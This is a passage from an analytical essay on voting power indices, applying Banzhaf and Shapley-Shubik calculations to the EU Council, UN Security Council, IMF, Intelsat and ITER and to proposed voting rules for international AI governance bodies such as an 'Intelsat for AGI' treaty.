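| 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When all six votes are necessary, each of the four names has a veto and a quarter of the power, so the party with two names has half. At a threshold of five, the other two members have four votes between them and need only one of that party's names, so each of its names has less power.

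Splitting a member in two can raise its power on one index and lower it on the other. Suppose one member has two votes, four others have one each, and a proposal needs five. If the largest member splits into two members with one vote each, their combined Shapley-Shubik index is 33%, down from 40% before the split, while their combined Banzhaf index is 33%, up from 29%.

Aziz and colleagues prove that a party that splits in two can at most double its share on either index. For the Shapley-Shubik index in a body of n members, the exact limits are that splitting multiplies the party's share by 2n/(n + 1) or divides it by (n + 1)/2. In a nine-member body, a party could therefore multiply its share by at most 1.8, but it could also cut it to a fifth.

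They also prove that finding out whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large body. They regard this difficulty as a barrier to manipulation, but it would not protect a small AI board, where a party with a modest number of votes could try every split on a laptop.

These results assume that each member receives a payoff in proportion to its index. If a party splits its votes between two names that always vote together, the same groups of parties can pass a proposal as before, so the party has no more influence over whether a model is released. It gains only if the body distributes something, such as computing time, according to the index, or if each name can bargain for its own share.

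Splitting into several members is a more serious problem when membership itself brings votes. A company that joined a seven-member board along with two of its subsidiaries would have three votes instead of one, and would be the bloc of three described above. Splitting also helps under a double majority, which requires both enough votes and enough members, because each subsidiary counts as another member. A treaty or charter could prevent this by counting members under common control as one.

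### Members with known views

The coin-toss model makes all combinations of votes equally likely, but a government with extreme views may rarely be on the winning side. *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1996) illustrates the problem with a council of seven governments, numbered from least to most in favour of European integration. Each government has one vote and a proposal needs five votes to pass, so the usual indices give each government one-seventh of the power.

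There are 21 ways to choose five governments out of seven. Garrett and Tsebelis argued that most of these coalitions could never form. Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, could not pass a proposal without government 5, because any change that appeals to both 4 and 6 also appeals to 5, whose views lie between theirs. Only three coalitions of five have no such gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three coalitions, 2 and 6 belong to two, and 1 and 7 belong to one. Dividing power in proportion to these memberships gives 20% to each of the three central governments, 13% each to 2 and 6, and 7% each to 1 and 7.

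Garrett and Tsebelis applied this reasoning to Britain and Germany, which then had equal votes in the Council and therefore equal power on any standard index. They considered that result absurd because observers agreed that Britain had been isolated since it joined.

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover objected to the calculation as well as its purpose. Garrett and Tsebelis had required the governments voting yes to be neighbours, but not those voting no. If each government votes for the proposal or the existing policy, whichever is closer to its own view, the two sides must lie at opposite ends of the scale. Governments 2 to 6 could then never form a coalition, because their opponents, 1 and 7, are not neighbours. Correcting this in the example leaves two coalitions and narrows the gap, but each central government still has 20% of the power, twice the 10% held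 by each of the others.

The main reply is that the indices are meant for judging constitutions. Felsenthal and Machover argued that people who write a constitution should judge it from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for reasoning without knowing whose interests a rule will serve. Governments and their alliances change, and Britain and Spain might disagree about fishing but agree on another issue in the same year. Voting weights based on this year's disagreements could be unfair after the next election.

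Other defenders of the indices had already made this argument, and Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) had replied in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* that the veil does not produce a neutral starting point. If all possible states of the world are treated as equally likely, the results depend on how the analyst divides them up. For example, if the analyst lists an AI body's options as releasing a model or withholding it, withholding has a probability of one half. If the analyst splits release into full and restricted release, that probability falls to one third, although nobody has learned anything new about the members.

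How far the constitutional argument applies to AI depends on how long the disagreements are likely to last. A country that is home to leading AI developers and one that only buys their products may disagree about release for decades, whichever parties govern them, so a designer who ignored that division would discard useful information. By contrast, their views on a particular shutdown could depend on whose infrastructure was at risk at the time.

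### Whether preferences belong in a measure of power

One way to meet the criticism is to build preferences into the index. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg helped develop an index of this kind in the 1990s and returned to it in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011). The index uses game theory to predict the outcome from the members' preferences and the procedure, then measures how close the outcome is, on average, to what each member wanted.

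Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, objected that this index measures success, not power. It would have rated Luxembourg as powerful in the early Council, where Luxembourg could not change any result but often agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands and so tended to get outcomes it liked. They also imagined a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon. The leader's little brother has no say but usually wants the same things, so he would score higher than the boys who can vote.

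Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler went further in 2005 and claimed that no index based on preferences could measure power. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Napel and Widgrén, 2005) sets out their argument and then replies to it. Braham and Holler regarded power as a general ability. Salt is soluble even if nobody puts it in water, and in the same way, a member that can block a decision has that power whether or not it ever wants to block anything. On this view, a government with a veto over the release of AI models is powerful even if it favours every release.

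Napel and Widgrén replied that what one party can achieve depends on how others will respond, and others respond to what they believe the party wants. They also pointed out that calling something soluble does not settle how soluble it is. In another of their examples, a person never takes the lift. Braham and Holler would remove the lift from the person's options if the reason was a phobia, but not if it was a strong preference for exercise. Napel and Widgrén saw no clear line between the two, and concluded that a rule against considering preferences must be arbitrary.

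Both sides have a point, because they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to grant a veto should follow Braham and Holler, since the holder may later change its mind, but predicting the next decision requires asking whether the other members expect the holder to use the veto.

Napel and Widgrén's earlier paper offers a framework that covers both cases. It first measures a party's power in a particular situation by comparing the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the result if that party had acted differently or wanted something different. Suppose three members choose a number by majority vote, and the middle member's preferred number wins. If the middle member wants a slightly higher number, the outcome rises by the same amount, but a slight change in what either of the others wants has no effect. The middle member therefore has a power of one and the others have zero.

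The second step averages this effect over all the situations that might arise. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index are two such averages. An analyst who knows more about the members can use realistic preferences and procedures instead. The framework makes the disputed assumptions explicit, but the quality of the results still depends on how well those assumptions are chosen.

### The sole right to propose

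Suppose an AI body decides how many months of safety testing a new model must undergo before release. Members A to E have 19% of the votes each, F has 5%, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. Any three of the larger members can pass a proposal, but two of them with F cannot, so F has zero power on every index.

The members want 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months of testing respectively, and each votes for a proposal only if it is closer than the existing rule to the number that member wants. If anyone can propose amendments, the body should settle on C's choice of 6 months, because no other number can beat it. The next table shows what happens if only one member can make a proposal, in whole months, and the others must accept or reject it without changes.

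| Only proposer | Preferred months | Result if there is no testing rule now | Result if the rule is now 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| F | 12 | 11 | 6 |

With no testing rule in place, F can propose 11 months of testing. C would prefer 6, which is five months from F's proposal and six from no testing, so it votes yes along with D and E, and the proposal passes. F has 5% of the votes and an index of zero, yet the result is within one month of the length it wants.

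The last column shows the limit of this power. If the rule is already 5 months, C will accept 6 but not 7, and F can do no better than C could. A proposer's power thus depends on how much the other members dislike what happens if they refuse, and on their being unable to amend the proposal or wait for a better one.

In their 1996 paper, Garrett and Tsebelis used this logic to explain the influence of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws but has no vote in the Council. In their seven-government example, the existing policy suits government 1 and the Commission wants more integration than any government does. The Commission needs the support of government 3, but it can get a policy close to what government 5 wants. When the Council must be unanimous, the Commission loses this advantage, because amending a proposal is then as easy as passing it.

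The main real example is a 1989 law on exhaust emissions from small cars. The European Parliament wanted stricter standards than most of the Council did, and threatened to reject the law unless the Commission adopted its amendments. The Commission adopted them. The Council could then pass the stricter version by a qualified majority, change it unanimously or let the law fail, which would have left carmakers with a divided market. At least three governments agreed with Parliament, so the Council could not unanimously weaken the standards, and a reluctant majority accepted them. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the governments' voting weights alone would not have predicted the outcome.

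Felsenthal and Machover replied that theorists can combine several voting bodies into one large game and calculate power for the whole procedure. This works for a rule such as "the Council and Parliament must both agree". It does not cover choosing what to propose, which was the source of F's influence in the example.

Napel and Widgrén's framework can include that choice. *Strategic Power Revisited* calculates power for a proposer facing five voters, four of whom must accept its offer. Everyone's preferred policy is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the existing policy is 0. On average, a small shift in the proposer's preferred policy moves the outcome by 0.625 times the size of the shift, compared with 0.15 times for a shift by any one voter. The proposer therefore has about four times as much influence as each voter, but slightly less than the five voters combined.

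The standard indices may still be useful when one body proposes and another votes. Napel reports that in 2011 he and Widgrén compared the two approaches for EU decisions and found the standard indices to be rather good first approximations. This supports using the indices for the members who vote, but a standard calculation of the Council's voting power leaves out a proposer that has no vote.

### Who prepares the safety evidence

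Members of an AI body will seldom be able to test a model themselves, so they will rely on a developer, a technical secretariat or an outside evaluator to choose the tests and summarise the results. Abeltino and colleagues cite research on international politics in which actors gain influence beyond their formal authority from having access to information and from linking groups that are not otherwise connected. An evaluator that stands between a developer and the governments voting on the developer's model has both advantages.

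Suppose seven members are voting on whether to release an AI system, and release needs four votes. The first member will accept a risk of a serious accident of up to 1%, the second up to 2%, and so on to 7%. Two reasonable testing methods put the risk at 3% and 5%. If the evaluator reports 3%, five members vote for release and it passes, but if the evaluator reports 5%, only three do and it fails. Whoever chooses the method decides the outcome without casting a vote, and the members may not know that there was a choice.

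Timing can matter as much as content. If a developer needs the body's approval before releasing a model, an evaluator can block the release by not finishing its report. If the developer may release the model unless the body objects by a deadline, the same delay lets the model through. A developer that prepares its own safety evidence would benefit from the deadline rule and suffer from the approval rule.

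Control over evidence is weaker than a sole right to propose, because members can discount a report from someone with an obvious interest in the result. They can also commission a second evaluation, or require the evaluator to publish every test it ran and let any member request more tests. These measures work only if some members have the necessary expertise and access to the model.

### Designing a body and judging one

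The designers of a body that governs an AI system control its written rules, so they should give most attention to who can propose, who can amend and what happens if no proposal passes. They should treat the choice of evaluator as part of the voting system, because carefully balanced voting weights do little to spread influence if one member controls the evidence. Rules on common control also belong in the founding document, because taking away extra seats that a member holds under other names might later require the votes of those seats.

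Designers should rely less on predictions about preferences at this stage, especially for a body meant to last decades. They can still recalculate power for the blocs they consider most likely, such as allied governments or directors appointed by the same trust. If a plausible alliance would turn a balanced board into one with a dictator, they can change the weights or the threshold before anyone joins.

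For an existing body, actual preferences and alliances matter much more. Napel and Widgrén contrast the search for fair voting weights with advising Margaret Thatcher during the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that extended majority voting in the Council. An adviser who ignored what the other governments wanted would have been of little use to her. Felsenthal and Machover accept that a study of actual power must include such information, but would keep the a priori figure as a benchmark. If a member loses more often than expected from its votes, comparing its actual power with the benchmark helps show whether the cause is the rules or a lack of allies.

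## What the calculations show for existing institutions

Several public bodies have used voting rules that gave members far more or far less influence than their votes suggested. Sometimes a member's votes could never change the outcome, and sometimes the effect of a rule meant to restrain one member depended on which members allied with each other.

### Members with votes but no power

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome of a weighted vote in the Council, where ministers of the six founding countries passed the laws of the European Economic Community (EEC). France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Of the 32 possible combinations of the other members' votes, each of the three largest members was pivotal in 10, Belgium and the Netherlands in six each,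 and Luxembourg in none. These pivotal cases, or swings, total 42, so the Banzhaf indices are 10/42 (24%), 6/42 (14%) and zero, respectively.

Luxembourg's position was stronger in practice. In 1966 the six governments informally agreed to postpone a majority decision whenever a member felt that very important interests were at risk. Read strictly, this "Luxembourg Compromise" gave every government a veto. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) leaves the compromise out of its calculations because it never amended the treaties, but credits it with a lasting culture of consensus in the Council.

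When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the members renegotiated their votes. The four largest members received ten each, Belgium and the Netherlands five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell, but it gained power for the first time. The indices in this table come from Antonakakis and colleagues.

| Period | Luxembourg's votes | Votes needed | Combinations in which Luxembourg is pivotal | Banzhaf index |
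|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1972 | 1 of 17 | 12 | 0 of 32 | 0% |
| 1973–1980 | 2 of 58 | 41 | 5 of 256 | 1.6% |
| 1981–1985 | 2 of 63 | 45 | 26 of 512 | 4.1% |
| 1986–1994 | 2 of 76 | 54 | 40 of 2,048 | 1.8% |

The jump in 1981 is the most surprising, because Greece joined with five votes and nobody else's votes changed. Seven of the ten members then had votes in multiples of five. If those seven produced 40 votes for a proposal, the proposal was five short, and any two of the three smallest members could fill the gap. Luxembourg's two votes were therefore worth as much as Denmark's or Ireland's three. Before Greece joined, 40 votes were only one short, and any of the three smallest members could supply the missing vote, so Luxembourg mattered only if Denmark and Ireland both refused.

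Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, named this effect the paradox of new members. When a body adds members, an existing member can gain power even though its share of the votes shrinks. They also found real cases in the US Electoral College after new states joined. Hosli, in *Admission of European Free Trade Association states to the European Community*, calculated that a later round of admissions would again raise Luxembourg's power and reduce that of every other existing member. When Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, Luxembourg's Banzhaf index rose from 1.8% to 2.3%, while every other existing member's fell.

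The paradox does not depend on counting swings. *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers* (Montero, 2010) also finds it in a model where members bargain over money and a majority decides. In that model, most members would have favoured the 1981 enlargement even if they had to share a fixed budget with Greece.

In 1958, three of the six supervisors on the governing board of Nassau County, New York, were powerless. The supervisors had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three supervisors with the most votes could pass it. One of them with all three of the others had at most 14 votes, so the supervisors with three, one and one votes could never affect the result. The two with nine votes both represented Hempstead, the largest town. Whenever they agreed, their 18 votes were enough to decide the result, so the supervisor with seven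 votes couldn't affect it either.

In 1967, the judges in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, a case about two counties, ruled that New York counties must match voting power to population. They gave the example of a legislator who represents 60% of the population and casts 60% of the votes. Such a plan would be invalid because that legislator would have all the power under majority rule, even though the votes match the population.

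Three years later the same court, New York's highest, struck down Nassau's allocation because Hempstead had 57.12% of the population but only 49.6% of the votes. The county's next plan gave Hempstead's supervisors 70 of 130 votes and set the threshold at 71, so they had a majority but still needed one more vote to pass a measure. The court accepted this plan in 1973 because every municipality's share of voting power was within four percentage points of its share of the population. In *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* (1984), the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let stand a similar plan with 108 votes and a threshold of 65. The last column of the table shows the effect on that plan if Hempstead's two supervisors vote as a bloc.

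| Municipality | Share of population | Votes | Official share of power | Banzhaf index if Hempstead votes as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 53.9% | 70% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 21.2% | 10% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 17.3% | 10% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 5.8% | 10% |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 1.9% | 0% |

The official figures treat Hempstead's supervisors as independent voters and add their indices together. On that assumption, the plan fits the population well. But Glen Cove is pivotal in only one of 32 combinations, and in that one Hempstead's supervisors vote on opposite sides. Glen Cove therefore had no voting power when Hempstead's supervisors voted together, even though county law guaranteed every town and city some.

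In 1989, the US Supreme Court rejected Banzhaf's method in a case on New York City's Board of Estimate, calling it an unrealistic way to tell whether citizens have an equal voice. In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled against Nassau County's weighted voting, and the county replaced its board with a legislature elected by district.

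### Vetoes at the Security Council and the IMF

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten that rotate. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and the agreement of all five permanent members. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, but the standard calculation assumes that every member votes yes or no.

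The permanent members together have 98% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 83% on the Banzhaf index. The indices differ more when individual members are compared. A permanent member has about 105 times as much power as a rotating member on the Shapley-Shubik index, but about ten times as much on the Banzhaf index. The table gives each member's chance of being pivotal under the two assumptions about how votes are related.

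| | Permanent member | Rotating member |
|---|---|---|
| Every member tosses a coin (Banzhaf measure) | 5.2% | 0.51% |
| Proposals vary in appeal (Shapley-Shubik index) | 19.6% | 0.19% |

A permanent member is pivotal when the other four permanent members and at least four rotating members vote yes. If every member votes by coin toss, the other four permanent members all vote yes only one time in 16. If some proposals appeal to nearly everyone, those four all vote yes one time in five, and when they do, at least four rotating members almost always do too.

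A rotating member is pivotal less often than a permanent one, because its vote decides the outcome only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine rotating members vote yes. A proposal that appeals to all five permanent members will usually attract more than three of those nine, so the last rotating member's vote makes no difference. When proposals vary in appeal, a permanent member is therefore pivotal almost four times as often as when votes are coin tosses, and a rotating member about a third as often.

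Both indices show that enlarging the Council without reforming the veto left most of the voting power with the permanent members. Until the mid-1960s the Council had six rotating members and needed seven of 11 votes to pass a resolution. Adding four rotating seats reduced the permanent members' combined share from 98.7% to 98.1% on the Shapley-Shubik index and from 90% to 83% on the Banzhaf index. A single rotating member is pivotal in about 0.5% of vote combinations under either arrangement. Under the present rule, only 2.6% of all vote combinations pass a resolution.

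The United States has 16.49% of the votes at the IMF, enough to veto decisions that need an 85% majority. Other members can block these decisions only in groups. Japan, China and Germany together have 17.5%, and the 27 EU members have about 25.5%. The 85% rule also covers changes to the financial quotas on which votes depend, so the United States can block quota changes that would end its veto. It would lose the veto if all the other members' votes grew by about 12% and its own total stayed the same, because its share would fall to 15%.

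Petróczy calculated Banzhaf indices from the voting weights of May 2025:

| Member | Share of votes | Index at a 50% threshold | Index at an 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

For ordinary decisions, the United States has a considerably larger share of the power than of the votes, and the other large members have a smaller one. In the last column, which covers the 85% rule, the United States scores the same as Japan and Germany, even though it is the only country with a veto. This is because the Banzhaf index treats each country's vote as a coin toss. Coin tosses hardly ever produce 85% of the votes, and when they do, the total is barely above the threshold, so losing Japan would defeat the proposal just as losing the United States would. Real proposals often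 have nearly unanimous support. If only Japan objects, a proposal still has 93.86% of the votes and passes, but if only the United States objects, it fails. Used alone, the Banzhaf index therefore understates the influence of the United States under the 85% rule.

Among the thresholds Petróczy tested, the total difference between power and votes is smallest at about 58%, where the American index is 16.94%. A threshold of 60% minimizes the largest mismatch for any single member, which is Djibouti's, at 1.149 times as much power as its share of the votes.

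If each member votes by tossing a coin, the vote totals form a bell curve around the halfway point. The other 190 members' votes cluster more tightly around the middle than the total that includes the large American block. This clustering helps the United States at a 50% threshold, because the others are nearly always split closely enough for its votes to decide the outcome, but hurts it at 85%, because the others rarely come within reach of the threshold. The two effects cancel out somewhere around 58% to 60%, which is why the best threshold lies in this range.

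But a higher threshold makes decisions harder to pass. About half of all combinations of votes pass at a threshold of 50%, compared with only 26% at 58% and 20% at 60%. And a closer match between power and votes is an improvement only if the votes are allocated correctly. Petróczy notes that members' actual quotas still differ substantially from those the IMF's own economic formula would give them.

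### Restraining the largest member

Some treaties have given one member most of the votes but required it to find partners. The clearest example is Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Votes depended on each country's long-distance telephone traffic, which gave the United States just over 60%. A cap on new members' votes kept the US share from falling below 50.5%, so under majority rule it would have remained a dictator.

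However, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the interim rules required the United States' votes plus another 12.5% for 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed support from at least one European country. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, and the three non-European allies then had exactly enough votes to meet it.

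The effect on Europe is clearest if the European countries vote as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as another. During the first 60 days, the United States and Europe each have a veto and the other bloc is powerless, so the Banzhaf indices are 50%, 50% and 0%. Afterwards, the United States can pass a decision with either bloc, and the indices are 60%, 20% and 20%. The 50, 49 and 1 split gives the same figures at thresholds of 52 and 51. Europe still has about 30% of the votes after the first 60 days, but only as much power as the other bloc, which has 8.5%.

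That calculation understates Europe's influence in one respect. Canada, Australia and Japan all had to agree to reach 8.5%, and if one of them refused, the United States again needed a European vote. On the other hand, Britain had insisted that the European countries be free to vote separately, so the United States could seek support from the most willing of them even in the first 60 days. The deadline probably also mattered before it expired, since European governments knew how long they could hold out. Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously, so we cannot tell from its votes how often the threat to wait them out worked.

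The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes. That was enough to block the two-thirds majority that the board of governors needed for matters of substance. But a decision could also pass with the support of all but three governors, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that draws partly on conversations with language models. The United States therefore needed three other governors to join it in blocking a decision.

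ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, has a similar imbalance in Europe's favour. Europe contributes 45.6% and has the same share of the votes, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. How much power this gives Europe depends almost entirely on the threshold:

| Votes needed | Europe's Banzhaf index | Each other member's index |
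|---|---|---|
| More than half | 84% | 2.7% |
| Two-thirds | 41% | 9.8% |
| Unanimity | 14% | 14% |

Under a simple majority rule, Europe can win with any one partner, and only all six other members together can defeat it. A two-thirds threshold gives Europe a veto but requires it to find three partners to win, which brings its index much closer to its vote share. ITER requires unanimity on matters including its budget, choice of director-general, new members and amendments, so Europe's extra votes give it no extra influence on those decisions.

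The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, protects particular interests without weighting anyone's vote. Its council has 36 members. Four seats go to the largest consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the largest investors in mining them and four to exporters, while most of the other 24 go to developing countries. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the whole council, and no chamber may have a majority against it. (The Global Fund, which finances health programmes, also requires agreement from separate blocs.)

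A member's power to block thus depends on its chamber. Stopping a decision takes 13 countries across the whole council but only three in a chamber of four, so three large investors can defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. No investor has a veto alone, unlike the permanent members of the Security Council. Forethought reports that the United States had wanted weighted votes and never joined. Chambers can protect a powerful country's interests but may not give it enough control to persuade it to take part.

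### What large and small countries deserve

The examples so far compare power with votes, but they don't test whether the votes themselves are fair. For countries of different sizes, the usual standard of fairness comes from Penrose. He thought that if countries' power rose in proportion to population, large countries would have more influence than their number of citizens justified.

His argument treats the system as a vote by citizens at home followed by a vote by their government in the international body. If each of N citizens votes by tossing a coin, the chance that one of them decides the national vote is about √(2/πN). That is about one in 1,250 in a country of a million voters and one in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. A hundred times as many voters reduces each one's chance only tenfold, because ties among the other voters are still about a tenth as common.

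A citizen's influence on the international body is this chance multiplied by the country's Banzhaf measure. For all citizens to have equal influence, the Banzhaf measure must be proportional to the square root of the population, so the country of 100 million should have ten times the power of the country of one million. Giving countries votes in proportion to the square root of their population achieves this only if the threshold makes each country's power proportional to its votes.

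The Council of the European Union, which succeeded the EEC's Council, is the natural place to apply Penrose's rule. Since 2014 most of its decisions have required a double majority: at least 55% of member states (now 15 of 27), which together must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The population condition favours large countries, while the count of states favours small ones. The population shares and indices in this table are from *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*. The third column shows what the rule would give each country.

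| Country | Share of population | Share under the square-root rule | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 18.1% |
| France | 15.2% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 13.6% |
| Poland | 8.2% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Belgium | 2.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Croatia | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The Banzhaf index is the right measure to compare with Penrose's standard, because both treat each vote as a coin toss. By that measure, the double majority gives too much power to the largest and very smallest countries and too little to countries about the size of Belgium.

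Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, prefer another standard, based on a model in which citizens of the same country tend to share opinions and each government takes the position of its median citizen. Each of a country's N citizens has a one-in-N chance of being the median, so a country's power should be proportional to its population. Under this model, the Shapley-Shubik index is also the right measure of that power. By this standard, Germany has roughly the right amount of power, Poland has too little, and Malta has about seven times as much as it should.

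The choice between these standards depends on how people vote, which researchers can check. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* compared the coin-toss assumption with American and European election results and rejected it. The chance of a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to the size of the electorate, because large electorates produce fewer close results than coin tosses would. This is a serious problem for the square-root rule as a description of real elections, but its defenders can still reply, as they do for the indices generally, that a constitution should not build in present patterns of opinion.

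The double majority also allows the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices to rank members in different orders, which never happens in ordinary weighted voting. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia vote as a bloc, they are more powerful than Germany on the Banzhaf index but less powerful on the Shapley-Shubik index. The indices also don't reflect every rule that matters. At least four countries must oppose a law to block it, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do so by themselves, although they have 47% of the population. Petróczy and Csató leave this condition out, noting that it changes the result in only 21 of the 134 million possible combinations of votes. Those 21 would almost never occur if countries voted at random, but three large countries could realistically form an alliance.

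Only 13.2% of all combinations of states pass under the present rule. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60%. Petróczy and Csató calculate that this would shift power strongly towards small countries, because a proposal would need 17 states instead of 15. They also calculate that the share of passing combinations would fall to 8.4%. Lowering the thresholds to 61% of the population and 14 states would raise that share to 20.8%, and no country would lose more than 2% of its power.

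Even such a modest reform would face opposition. Petróczy and Csató tested population thresholds from 51% to 80% and state thresholds from 11 to 20. They found that every combination that would make decisions easier reduces the power of either most countries or the countries with most of the population.

### The next enlargement

New members would change the balance of power again. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* examines the admission of six countries in that region, followed by Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. The six would add only 3.9% to the EU's population but would raise the number of states needed for a decision from 15 to 19. Large countries would lose power and the smallest existing members would gain it, another example of the paradox of new members.

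Part of this gain comes from rounding. The 55% threshold requires 15 of 27 states (55.6%) but 19 of 33 (57.6%), because 55% of 33 is just over 18. With all nine new members, the requirement would be 20 of 36, or 55.6% again. Every current member would then have a smaller share of power than it has now. Ukraine would rank fifth, ahead of Poland, with a Banzhaf index of 5.4%.

These indices are rescaled, so a small country's higher score in a Union of 33 does not prove that its vote would decide more proposals. Luxembourg did gain in absolute terms when Greece joined in 1981, because the share of combinations in which it was pivotal rose from 2.0% to 5.1%.

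Enlargement can reduce the older EU members' share of power without removing their ability to block decisions. Ehin's *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* finds that the founding members, and the large states as a group, could still block decisions in a Union of 30, 33 or 36 members. The six founders now have 54% of the EU's population, and 35% is enough to block. They would mainly lose power to get proposals passed, which would require the support of more small states.

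## Voting rules proposed for international AI bodies

To calculate voting power in a proposed body, an analyst needs to know who would vote, with what weight and at what threshold. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan specifies all three and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong and published them to invite criticism. The draft treaty can give the United States far more power than the description of the plan suggests.

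### Who votes in Intelsat for AGI

The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced computer chips. Members vote according to their ownership shares in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
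| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other investors | 23% | Countries only |

Countries in good standing are those that have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members. They would split half of their 10% equally and half in proportion to population. The plan gives voting rights only to countries, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Non-members in good standing might therefore get a share of the profits but no vote.

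Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes. The United States has 52%, so it is a "dictator" in the voting-theory sense: it decides these matters alone, and the other members' votes can't change the result. Forethought accepts this because it makes decisions quicker and the US government more likely to agree to the plan.

Other members' influence therefore depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty lists nine kinds: choosing the company that builds the AI, constraining its model spec, deploying a model, releasing its weights, passing intellectual property to private companies, turning away a willing member, judging whether a non-member is in good standing, amending the treaty, and enforcing it.

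The list leaves out starting or pausing a training run and taking a deployed model out of service. Another clause requires a supermajority to agree on a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety measures that developers must take as their models become more capable. Such a policy could restrict training, but if it did not cover a particular training run, the United States could proceed even if every other member objected. The draft also has no procedure for determining whether a decision is major. If this is decided by an ordinary vote, the United States could determine alone when it needs other members' consent.

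### Shares that carry no votes

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. A country with 52% of the equity could have more than 52% of the votes, because companies and individuals can buy shares but can't vote, and unsold shares carry no votes. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, so some of it could remain unsold for years.

If the threshold is two-thirds of the votes that members can cast, the United States meets it alone whenever the other members' votes total no more than half its own (26 points, where each point is 1% of the equity).

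| Who can vote | Points with votes | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The same, after countries buy 1 more point | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| The same, after countries buy 12 more points | 89 | 58.4% | 7.3 |
| Everyone, after countries buy all 23 points | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

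Even after the project sells all its shares, the United States would have sole control of the two-thirds vote if companies held at least 22 of the 23 points. If countries in good standing have no votes, companies would need only 12.

The treaty could instead require two-thirds of all equity, counting unsold and non-voting shares. While only the founders can vote, they hold 67 of the 100 points, a third of a point more than the threshold, so any founder with more than a third of a point could veto a major decision. The draft's wording, "supermajority (⅔) vote share", leaves unclear whether unsold shares count. In the project's first years, whether they count would determine if the United States could meet the threshold alone or needed nearly every other founder.

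### Two versions of the rule for major decisions

Forethought's description of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition. If only the founders can vote and unsold shares don't count, the treaty makes the United States a dictator for major decisions as well as ordinary ones. It would need no other member's support to release model weights, remove the ban on AI loyal to a single country or amend the treaty.

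With the second condition, the United States needs yes votes from any five of the other eight founders. At least five of them vote yes in 93 of their 256 possible combinations of votes, so the United States has a Banzhaf measure of 93/256, or 36%. Another founder is pivotal when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven vote yes, which happens in 35 of 256 combinations, or 14%.

| | United States | Each other founder |
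|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 36% | 14% |
| Banzhaf index | 25% | 9% |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 44% | 7% |
| Power to block | 100% | 38% |
| Power to initiate | 22% | 8% |

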